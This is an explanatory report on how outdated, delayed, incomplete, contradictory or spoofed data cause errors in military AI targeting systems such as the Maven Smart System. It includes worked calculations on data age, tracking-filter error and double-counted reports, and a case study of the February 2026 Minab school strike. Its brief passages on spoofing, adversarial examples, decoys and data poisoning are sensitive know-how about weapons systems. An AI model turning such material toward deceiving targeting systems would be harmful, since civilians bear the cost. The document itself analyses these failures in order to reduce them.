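# How stale, late, incomplete and falsified data mislead military AI

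## What data a targeting system uses and how they go wrong

Armed forces use software to find, identify, rank and recommend targets. A learned targeting system is software of this kind that engineers have trained on examples instead of writing all its rules by hand. The term applies whether or not a person approves each result. Many learned targeting systems are decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and recommend actions to a person who decides.

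All targeting systems depend on data, and data from a war are often old, late, partial, contradictory or planted by an enemy. Software can process such data exactly as its designers intended and still put the wrong building on a target list. The best-known recent case is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which a preliminary military assessment traced to outdated intelligence maps. However, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) found it unclear whether AI had any part in the strike.

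### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship platform for this work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, pulled out after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor and built the platform.

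Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the US combatant commands and NATO. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel use it, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) also reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war on Iran, which works out at about one every three minutes. The officials also say the system processes some 6 million pages of text a day.

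The government owns the Maven platform and the data, and a contractor operates the platform, according to a Marine Corps message relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Some allies dislike that arrangement. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven in April 2026 because he would not allow a private firm's employees into a national military database. Palantir replies, in TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, that the customer decides whether Palantir's staff take part.

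Only part of Maven was trained on examples. CSIS describes computer-vision models that find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Large language models, trained on broad collections of text, answer questions in plain English, find patterns across thousands of those detections and help analysts develop courses of action. The rest is conventional software: a map, a document store, access rights for each role, and forms that carry requests from one desk to the next.

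*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) finds the same mixture in MetaConstellation, another Palantir product. Its trained models identify vehicles and buildings, while rules written by the user determine when it sends an alert. The paper also notes that decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it ran on hand-made decision trees. Faulty data can cause errors in either the trained models or the rules. Even a map that uses no machine learning will display a wrong record.

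### One target, from archive to strike

Suppose an enemy army stores rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. A targeting cell can learn of the warehouse in two ways. An analyst may have entered it in a database years ago as a target record, which gives the identity and location of a place, object or person and the justification for attacking it. Or a drone may film trucks at the warehouse doors this morning.

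CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. The sources include radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications, troop records and supply data. Each has its own operator and often its own format. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven from its start until 2021, recalled that before they had such software, his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

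Next, a vision model marks the trucks and the building and labels each with a category, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. A different program can supply the location. In the first field trials, a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur converted an object's position in the video into map coordinates, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A correct label can therefore have the wrong coordinates. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the functions that handle text. A March 2026 memo ordered oversight of the whole platform to move to the digital office.

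The labelled detection is then stored beside the old target record. A truck sighting is good for minutes, while a building's entry can stay accurate for decades or become false in an afternoon. It therefore matters what information the system keeps with each item. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to send Ukrainian forces up to 267 possible targets in a day during the war in Ukraine. These packages often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. A new detection is easy to time-stamp, but older target records need upkeep. CSIS names an office responsible for the models and one for the licences, but none for maintaining these records.

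Fusion is the step at which software combines reports that seem to be about the same thing. For a moving object, the result is a track, a running estimate of its position, motion and identity. For the warehouse, fusion joins the drone's report of trucks, perhaps an intercepted radio call, and the old entry that reads "rocket store". If the match is wrong, the software gives one object's identity to another. Even when the match is correct, several reports become a single symbol on a map, which hides their differences in age and quality. Maven can also take in data from sensors that were not part of its original design. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of Maven's development with the 18th Airborne Corps, describes this as a strength, but each new source also brings data that nobody planned for when training the models.

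Commanders can then generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations, missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank the targets by strategic importance, Klare writes. Another function proposes aircraft or launchers for each target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which requires current data on the commanders' own units. The system ranks targets by their recorded category without checking that it is still correct. Our warehouse, recorded as a "rocket store", therefore ranks as high after the army has left as it did on the day the army filled it.

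People then approve or refuse. In the 18th Airborne's exercises, as Probasco describes them, soldiers filter the possible targets down to the lawful ones, and the software sends each request up the chain of command. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders want firing units to reach a thousand decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. The 18th Airborne's cell had about 20 people. At that rate, if they all did nothing but decide, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

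After a strike, sensors record the damage and analysts write an assessment, which goes back into the targeting system. According to Klare, Maven can process these assessments and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistaken assessment is therefore used to choose the next targets.

### Training data and operating data

A targeting system uses two kinds of data, which fail in different ways and need different repairs. Training data are the examples the model learned from before anyone used it. Operating data are what sensors and databases supply while the system is in use.

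Maven's training set held at least 4 million human-labelled images of military objects, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, though that page is a copy of an encyclopedia entry and a weak source for the exact number. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a model performs badly on things its training data lacks, so one trained on few flat-roofed warehouses will do badly on flat roofs. Labels can also be wrong. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), which reports the experience of software practitioners, nine had dealt with noisy labels and four with inconsistent ones. An enemy or a careless supplier can also add false items to the set, which is called data poisoning.

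All these faults are in the model itself and recur whenever a similar scene comes up. They cause the model to miss objects or detect objects that are not there. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) lists both errors among the four types of failure behind the crashes of self-driving cars in San Francisco.

A stale record can cause errors even when the model is excellent, and it may affect one target or every target that relies on the same source. Retraining can help a model that mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, but a stale record has to be corrected directly. That takes a minute once somebody knows the entry is wrong, whereas the 18th Airborne and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing.

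Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when neither set of data contains errors. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become worse as the weather changed and went to the developers, who improved it for other conditions. That was a good outcome, helped by attentive users and nearby engineers. Maven's first models went to Somalia in 2017, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Manson.

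User feedback connects the two bodies of data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described early Maven as a project in which labelling, model building and user comments ran in parallel. If a user's "accept" later counts as a correct label, a hurried approval becomes a training example.

### The faults in operating data

The warehouse can illustrate each of the common ones.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
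|---|---|---|
| Stale | The data were correct when someone recorded them and no longer describe the world | The army left two years ago and a food market moved in; the record still reads "rocket store" |
| Late | The time between the observation and the moment its report is usable, the latency, is too long | Video of a rocket truck at the door reaches the cell after the truck has driven off |
| Incomplete | Something that bears on the decision is missing | The camera covers the loading dock and misses the flats upstairs |
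| Noisy or mislabelled | The signal is poor, or someone has attached the wrong name to it | Fog blurs the picture; an analyst tags a water tanker as a fuel truck |
| Discrepant | Reports about the same thing cannot all be true | One informant reports rockets inside, another reports flour |
| Spoofed | A sensor or database accepts a false signal or report as genuine | Enemy operators send headquarters-style radio traffic from the empty building |

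Spoofing is closely related to two other kinds of deception, adversarial examples and decoys. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical scout robot that takes its position from a phone mast while an enemy feeds it false readings. This is spoofing in the strict sense because the signal itself is false. The article also treats as spoofing a well-known trick in which researchers put tape on the 3 of a 35 mph speed limit sign and a Tesla accelerated towards 85. The camera accurately captured the altered sign, so the sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model misreads it. A decoy is simpler. It is a physical object that an army builds so that its enemy will mistake it for a real target.

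Discrepant data have one advantage over the other kinds, because the contradiction shows that something is wrong. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* gives the civilian example of one person with two recorded birthdays. An officer can see such a contradiction only if the software keeps both reports. If fusion keeps only the newer report, or the one from the more trusted source, the officer sees a single entry with no sign of the conflict.

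Defending against stale and spoofed data starts with provenance, the record of where the data came from, when it was made and who changed it. A date alone can mislead. If a clerk reformatted an entry last week, the "last updated" field will show last week, even if the entry is based on a ten-year-old photograph.

### Failures that are certain but unspecified

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the premise that an autonomous system performs as intended only on data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data for which its makers developed and tested it. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) sorts the most common problems into four groups: gaps in the data, poor quality, data that are "incorrect or false", and "discrepancies" between the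 data a system handled in development and the data it receives once an army deploys it.

"Discrepancies" in that list means distribution shift, not reports that contradict one another. The list also doesn't distinguish stale data from spoofed data, since both fit under "incorrect or false", although an army deals with stale data by looking at the site again and with spoofed data by detecting the deception.

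UNIDIR (2021) argues that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". It reasons that developers build and test a system on a limited sample of situations, while war produces more variety than any sample holds and opponents look for whatever the sample left out. The system will therefore meet a situation that nobody tested and fail in it. Developers cannot identify that situation in advance, because if they could, they would have tested it. *Popular Science* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people. If no test included radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the result until after the shooting.

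*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) supports the premise. It warns that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so they may be unable to cover all foreseeable uses and uncommon scenarios, let alone unforeseeable ones. However, the argument cannot establish whether a failure that is bound to happen eventually will be frequent or very rare.

The claim that faults are impossible to anticipate is strong for learned perception, where small changes in a scene can have effects that no one predicted. It is much weaker for records. Anyone can foresee that a ten-year-old entry may be out of date, and the remedy is revalidation, which means checking a target record again, against current information, before an attack. An army that skips this step takes a known risk. For faults that are harder to foresee, Spazian and colleagues point to a legal difficulty.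 It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet the knowledge that every such system sometimes fails may itself be grounds for anticipating harm.

### What a confidence score measures

Vision models usually attach a number to each label, and it is tempting to treat a high number as a sign that the data are sound. The arithmetic shows why it is no such thing. A typical image classifier turns a picture into one raw score, z, for each category that it knows. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

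p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If the model has three categories and our picture gets raw scores of 4 for warehouse, 1 for barracks and 0 for house, the shares are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. The screen shows "warehouse, 94%".

That calculation uses only the pixels and patterns from the training set, not the date of the picture or the identity of whoever sent it. If the same picture is run through the model two years later, the score is still 93.6 percent, whatever has happened to the building. A forged picture that resembles a warehouse closely enough gets the same score as a genuine one. Because the shares must add up to one, the model divides 100 percent among its three categories even when the building belongs to none of them.

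Engineers can calibrate a model by adjusting it until, for example, about nine in ten of the labels it scores at 90 percent are right. They do this on a test set, and the calibration holds for data that resemble that set. It is no longer guaranteed under distribution shift, when new data differ from the test set, and the scores often look no different.

A separate program can watch for such shift by comparing incoming data with the training data. This helps against fog but does little against a stale record, because an old photograph of a warehouse looks like any other. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* makes the related point that shift detectors are ill-suited to failures in which the underlying system's behavior changes but the data keep their usual distribution. The paper concerns streams of measurements over time, so it applies to targeting only by analogy.

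The officer needs to know whether the building is a lawful target now, but the 94% score measures only how well the picture fits a category. The officer might not notice the difference. Holland Michel described a scenario to *Popular Science* in which a reconnaissance drone rates an area as almost free of civilians because of bad or spoofed data. Soldiers who act on the rating might not know it was faulty, and in a fast engagement they might have no time to check.

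### The kinds of evidence

No single method can establish how often these faults lead to a wrong strike. Analysts can multiply a target's speed by the delay in the data to calculate how far it could have moved, or use a database's age to estimate the expected share of false entries. These results are only as good as their assumptions, and they show how large an error could be but not how many errors occurred.

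Official inquiries and press investigations have found errors, sometimes tracing them to a particular database field. But they cover only cases where something went badly wrong and somebody looked, so they can't show how often errors occur, and the cause can be hard to isolate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the first use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Its headline reports an increase in harm, but an increase after Maven's introduction would not by itself show that Maven caused it.

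Laboratory experiments can isolate the cause of an error, because a researcher can add fog, a decoy or a contradictory report, hold everything else constant and measure the change. They are less realistic, however, because they often use civilian models and scenes tidier than a front line. Observations from current wars involve real decoys and false signals, but the counts tend to come from the belligerents, who have reasons to inflate or hide them.

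Studies of human operators test whether the person approving a target catches bad data, mostly in simulators, where no lives are at stake. Audits show whether an organisation has rules for keeping its data current and whether its staff follow them. An audit can find that nobody has revalidated a warehouse as a target since the army left, but an inquiry is needed to establish whether anyone bombed a market there.

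## How much error delay and age produce: the calculations

The errors caused by delay, age and copied reports are easier to calculate than those caused by most other faults in data. Copied reports can make one old observation look like several new ones. Most of the inputs below are illustrative.

### Age of information

Engineers who design sensor networks measure freshness by the age of information, in the form that Kaul, Yates and Gruteser gave it in 2012. It is the current time minus the time of the newest observation received:

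A(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the current time, and u(t) is when a sensor made the newest observation that has reached the user. A grows by one second every second until a newer observation arrives, then drops to the time that observation spent in transit.

Age is counted from the observation, so fast transmission does not make old data newer. A ten-year-old photograph of our warehouse that crosses the network in a twentieth of a second is ten years and a twentieth of a second old when it arrives.

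Even when new pictures keep arriving, transmission often adds less to the latest picture's age than the wait for the next one. Suppose a drone passes the warehouse every ten minutes and each picture takes one minute to reach the targeting cell. The cell's latest picture is then between one and eleven minutes old, and six on average. Halving the transmission time cuts the average to five and a half minutes, while halving the interval between passes cuts it to three and a half.

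More pictures don't always help, because someone has to process them. Yates, Sun and colleagues, in *Age of Information*, a later survey, begin with queues that have a single server, such as one analyst who takes pictures in the order they come. If both the arrivals and the handling times are random in the simplest way, the average age is

(1/μ) × (1 + 1/b + b²/(1 − b))

where μ is the number of pictures that the analyst can clear per minute and b is the share of her time that they fill. At one picture per minute, the best she can do is an average age of about 3.5 minutes, when she is busy 53 percent of the time. At 90 percent the age rises to 10.2 minutes, since each new picture waits behind older ones. A cell can avoid this by taking the newest picture first and leaving some of the old ones unread.

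Age measures the time since the observation, whether or not the target has changed. To calculate error from age, an analyst needs a model of how the target changes.

### A moving target

Suppose the drone films a rocket truck at the warehouse door, then loses it for five minutes. If the truck can do 50 km/h, it may be anywhere within 50 × 5/60, or about 4.2 km, of the door, which is a circle of about 55 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after ten minutes it is about 218 square kilometres.

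Naval analysts call this the farthest-on circle. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) applies it to a submarine that has just torpedoed a ship. The burning ship marks where the submarine was, and the searchers arrive some time later. Hohzaki and Washburn note that the same problem occurs on land when a mobile launcher fires a missile.

The simple version of their search model shows why a late start is so costly. A searcher covers W square kilometres per hour, scattered evenly over the growing circle, and starts after a delay d. The target's top speed is S. Even if the search never ends, the expected number of detections is

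Z = W / (πS²d)

and the chance of at least one detection is 1 − exp(−Z). A drone that flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip 2 km wide covers 200 square kilometres per hour. If it starts looking for our truck one minute after the last sighting, its chance of ever finding it is 78 percent. After five minutes the chance is 26 percent, and after ten it is 14. Flying for longer cannot raise these figures, because the circle outgrows the search.

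The circle is a worst case. Hohzaki and Washburn point out that a typical submarine at its top practical speed of 15 knots empties its battery in 2.28 hours. After that, multiplying speed by time overstates how far it can travel. A truck mostly needs roads, which can rule out a large part of the 55 square kilometres. But a truck can also park under a roof, and a drone may then fly directly over it without detecting it.

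### The error in a tracking filter

Software that keeps a track has more to go on than a top speed, since it has estimated how fast the truck was going and in which direction. A tracking filter is the program that carries this estimate forward in time and corrects it with each new report. The simplest common type assumes nearly constant velocity. It moves the estimated position along the last known course and widens the uncertainty as it goes:

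σ² = σp² + t²σv² + qt³/3

- σ² is the variance of the position after the delay, and its square root σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.
- t is the time since the last report, in seconds.
- σp is the standard deviation of the position at the last report, in metres.
- σv is the standard deviation of the velocity at the last report, in metres per second.
- q is the strength of the random changes in velocity since then, in m²/s³. Over t seconds they add qt to the variance of the velocity.

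The position now is the old position, plus t times the old velocity, plus the effect of every small jolt since. An error in the old velocity therefore causes a position error that grows in proportion to t, with a variance that grows in proportion to t². A jolt at time s has t − s seconds to push the truck off course, and adding up the resulting variance, q(t − s)², over the whole delay gives qt³/3. The formula applies to each map direction separately and assumes that the errors in position and velocity at the last report are unrelated. The same qt³/3 term appears in *Transition Models*, part of the documentation for the Stone Soup tracking library.

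With σp = 10 m, σv = 2 m/s and q = 0.1 m²/s³, the terms grow like this:

| Delay | Initial position error (m²) | Velocity error (m²) | Random changes (m²) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 | 400 | 33 | 23 m |
| 60 s | 100 | 14,400 | 7,200 | 147 m |
| 120 s | 100 | 57,600 | 57,600 | 340 m |
| 300 s | 100 | 360,000 | 900,000 | 1,123 m |

After one minute the standard deviation is about 147 m, and a circle with a radius of about 360 m contains the truck 95 percent of the time. The camera's accuracy hardly matters by then. A sensor accurate to 1 m instead of 10 m would reduce the standard deviation only from 147.3 m to 147.0 m.

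The choice of q matters far more. *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (García-Fernández and Yi, 2021) sets q at 0.2 in its simulations, which gives our minute-old track a standard deviation of 170 m. Neither value of q comes from observing drivers who are trying to hide.

Such drivers also break the assumption of nearly constant velocity. If our truck was doing 50 km/h and stopped just after the last report, one minute later it is 833 m behind the predicted position. That is more than five and a half standard deviations, so the formula gives it a probability of less than one in a million, but trucks stop often. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) describes manoeuvres as large deviations from a constant-velocity path and sets out models for them, including one in which an acceleration persists for a while instead of changing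 at random from moment to moment. These models track a long turn better, but an engineer still has to specify how hard and for how long the target is likely to manoeuvre.

These calculations require a correct time stamp. If a minute-old report carries its time of arrival instead of its time of observation, the filter sets t to zero. The screen then shows the truck's position as accurate to within 10 m, when the truck may be 833 m further down the road. In 1991, a faulty clock calculation in a Patriot missile-defence battery caused a broadly similar timing error.

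### Reports that arrive out of order

Some sensors' reports take longer to arrive than others. A radar return may reach the cell in one second and a drone picture in ten, so the picture can arrive after the filter has updated its estimate to a later time than the picture shows. *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, 2000) calls this problem quite common in real multisensor systems.

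If the filter treats the picture as current, it moves the track back to where the truck used to be. It can discard the picture, but that loses information. It can also return to an estimate saved before the picture was taken, add the picture, and reprocess every later report. This gives the right answer, but longer delays require more storage and computing.

Retrodiction is a neater method. If the track is current to 12:00:10 when a picture stamped 12:00:04 arrives, the filter works backwards from its present estimate to calculate where the truck probably was at 12:00:04 and how uncertain that position is. It compares this position with the one in the picture, then shifts its present estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is large if the picture is accurate and the truck's position at 12:00:04 is strongly correlated with its present position.

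Bar-Shalom explains that going backwards is harder than going forwards because the jolts of the last six seconds have already affected the truck's current state, so the filter can't treat them as independent of it. Future jolts are independent of the current state, so a filter predicting forwards can add them as noise. One earlier method ignored the past jolts, and another only partly allowed for them. Bar-Shalom derived the exact equation for a report that falls within the last update interval, and a journal version followed in 2002.

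García-Fernández and Yi extended the exact treatment to many targets at once, where a late report may concern an object that appeared and vanished between two updates. They simulated 120 rounds of measurement on a scene with 19 targets and gave every fifth round a random delay, typically a step or two. Their error score, which combines misplaced, missed and false targets, was 3.44 when the filter discarded late reports, 3.28 when it assigned each one to the nearest on-time round, and 3.10 with exact processing. Exact processing cut the error by about a tenth compared with discarding late reports, and it lengthened the computation from 11.3 to 12.3 seconds. Much of the gain came from dating the start of a single track more accurately, so the gain could easily be larger or smaller in another scene.

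*On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) reports that, in practice, trackers process late measurements only up to a maximum delay, to limit storage, and disregard the rest. García-Fernández and Yi's program accepts a late report only if it falls within a window of the last few steps. Discarding a late report does little harm when a radar reports every second, because newer returns soon outweigh the lost one. It's riskier when reports are rare. If a picture that arrives after the cut-off is the only one since noon, it may also be the only evidence that the truck has parked beside a clinic.

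### A fixed target

A warehouse stays where it is, so the error in its record is a matter of whether the description still holds. If a constant fraction of sites changes use each year, the expected share of wrong records after T years without review is

1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the yearly rate of change. At 1 percent per year and ten years, this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Out of 1,000 records that were all correct at the start, about 95 are now wrong.

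The 1 percent is an illustration and has no measurement behind it. The result depends heavily on it, as the expected number of wrong records per 1,000 shows:

| Sites changing use per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 95 |
| 2% | 20 | 95 | 181 |
| 5% | 49 | 221 | 393 |

An army that knows only that its rate is between 0.1 and 5 percent can't tell whether ten of its decade-old records are wrong or nearly four hundred.

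Even when only a modest share of records are wrong, a list that a commander draws from them is likely to include an error. If records become wrong at a rate of 1 percent per year, a ten-year-old record has a 90.5 percent chance of still being right. The chance that ten such records are all right is e^(−1), or 37 percent, so a list of ten has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one wrong record. One wrong record can be enough to cause harm, as the preliminary assessment of the Minab strike suggests.

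Regular review reduces the number of wrong records but adds work. If staff check each record once every ten years on a rolling schedule, they make 100 checks a year per 1,000 records, and on average about 48 of those records are wrong at any moment. A two-year cycle takes 500 checks a year and leaves about 10 wrong. Revalidating a target just before an attack takes only one check and reduces the age of its data to hours or minutes, provided the check uses a new observation rather than the old photograph.

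The formula treats all sites as alike and their changes as independent, but real changes come in clusters. An army that abandons a province may empty a hundred depots in a week, and war speeds up changes that would take decades in peacetime. The average could still be 1 percent over a long period even if, at one moment, nearly all the records for one province are wrong. A record can also be wrong without making the site unlawful to attack, for example if the army has removed the rockets and now keeps fuel there. The 95 doesn't include records that were already false when somebody entered them.

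### Copied reports

Suppose one building in ten of this type is a rocket store. Before any report comes in, the odds that a given building is one are 1 to 9. An informant then reports rockets there. The report has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning it is ten times as likely if the building is a rocket store as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 9, a probability of 53 percent. If a second, independent report of the same quality agrees, the odds become 100 to 9 and the probability 92 percent.

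Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first. If the first has the word "rockets", the copy does too, whether or not there were any, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 53 percent. Software that treats the two reports as independent still shows 92 percent, and a second copy would raise that to 99 percent.

Such copies can arise without anyone meaning to deceive. An analyst looks up the old target record, sees "rocket store", and labels the building that way in this morning's drone picture. The label enters the system as a new report, and fusion counts it as support for the record that prompted it. The copy also carries today's date, which hides the age of the original. If the informant's report was ten years old and 1 percent of sites change use each year, the correct figure falls from 53 percent to about 48 percent, but the officer sees 92 percent.

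Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent, such as those of two analysts who studied the same blurred picture separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard result for measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size: k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports can ever be worth more than two.

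Shao and colleagues calculated the weight of three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source, each with a 65 percent chance of being right. Together they count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 at a dependence of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. A rule that counts each source once is therefore right for copies but discards evidence in the other cases. An officer who has learned to distrust repetition can be too cautious as well as too confident.

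The problem gets worse when systems exchange their conclusions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that pass a single observation back and forth, each fusing whatever it receives as if it were new. Both systems' stated uncertainty falls towards zero, which the book compares to the way a rumour becomes "true".

Suppose headquarters A has one sighting of the truck, accurate to 100 m, and sends its estimate to headquarters B, which has none. The two then take turns sending their latest estimates, and each combines what it receives with its own estimate as if the two were independent. In this naive fusion, the precisions (the inverses of the variances) add. If the original sighting has a precision of 1, B has 1 after the first message, A has 2 after the second, B has 3 after the third and A has 5 after the fourth. After ten messages A has 89, so its stated error has fallen to 100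 m divided by the square root of 89, or 10.6 m, without any new sighting of the truck.

The exact correction is to subtract the information the two sides already share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that this requires a system to track the pedigree, through all earlier fusions, of every item it has sent or received.

When engineers don't know how much information two estimates share, they use covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the estimates' precisions instead of their sum. Two estimates with errors of 100 m then combine into one with an error of 100 m, which is right if one is a copy of the other. If they are independent, the correct error is 71 m, so the method gains nothing from the second sighting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) regards this as a small loss in exchange for an error estimate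 that is not overconfident. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) finds the result often too conservative and derives tighter bounds for networks whose pattern of dependence is partly known.

Covariance intersection works on quantities such as position and speed. The label "rocket store" describes what a building is, and averaging two such labels doesn't reveal that one came from the other. To detect that, the system needs a record of each label's source.

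### Inputs without measured values

The algebra in these models is sound, but their inputs are a weak point. Tracker makers can measure sensor accuracy on a test range and log network delays. But q depends on how drivers behave when they expect an attack, which is much harder to measure.

The gap in published data is wider for target databases. Nobody has published measurements of how often listed sites change use, how the ages of the records are distributed, or what share of entries repeat an earlier one. The likelihood ratio of 10 is also a guess. Measuring it for one kind of source would require comparing that source's past reports with what was later found at the sites, including sites that nobody attacked.

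An army could measure some of this with little effort. If it rechecked the sites in 200 randomly chosen records and found 19 records wrong, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that between about 6 and 14 percent of the whole database was wrong. That estimate would be far more useful than the assumed 1 percent per year. Counting the copies would be harder, because an auditor can do it only where the database records where each entry came from.

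## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main US target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

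The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Anyone can check the satellite pictures, the video and the photographs of missile fragments, but nearly everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The site from 2013 to 2018

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and the base inside a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that Bloomberg studied commercial pictures and concluded that builders had finished the walls and entrances by 2017. The two accounts may differ because they rely on pictures from different dates.

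A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find online. 24ur's Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* notes that it had a website and an entry on Google Maps. Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the website, which put the school next to an IRGC compound.

When the missiles hit, the record had been wrong about one building, the school, for at least eight years. The IRGC still held the base next door, so a reviewer who asked whether the compound was still military would have correctly answered yes.

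### The analyst's note and the target database

The account of events from 2019 onwards depends on unnamed officials, and most of it comes from two news organisations. CNN published its main reports in July 2026. Bloomberg followed in September with an investigation that also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and to more than two dozen other people. Many outlets repeated the findings, but like the copied reports about our warehouse, these are not independent evidence. CNN and Bloomberg may also share sources.

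In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

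The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The DIA is replacing it with an automated system that uses AI, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

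Straight Arrow News names both MIDB and MARS as sources of the old intelligence on Iran. If that is right, finishing the move to MARS would not have been enough to fix the Minab entry, because errors copied from an old database remain in the new one unless somebody checks for them during the transfer.

*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the pseudonymous commentator dolos, offers a possible explanation for how several reviews missed a football pitch. It assumes that the military's catalogue of sites listed the whole compound under one number, with several aim points, including one on the building that became the school. Planners would then have copied the entry into a contingency plan for war with Iran and set the plan aside. No document or official has confirmed this, but it would explain the reviews, since each reviewer could truthfully confirm that the numbered site was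 a naval base. Correcting the entry would have meant removing one aim point from a valid target, which is a more precise change than relabelling a site.

A letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office to the defense secretary describes those reviews more harshly, saying the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If staff checked the entry only against old data, each review would have made it look more trustworthy without testing whether it was current.

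According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that the targeting staff had worked from seven-year-old satellite pictures in which no school appeared. Seven years before the strike was early 2019, but commercial pictures had already shown the pitch and the painted walls in 2018. Either the staff's pictures were more than seven years old, or they were too coarse, or they did show a school and nobody recognised it. If nobody recognised it, the error would be partly one of misreading, and newer pictures alone might not have prevented it.

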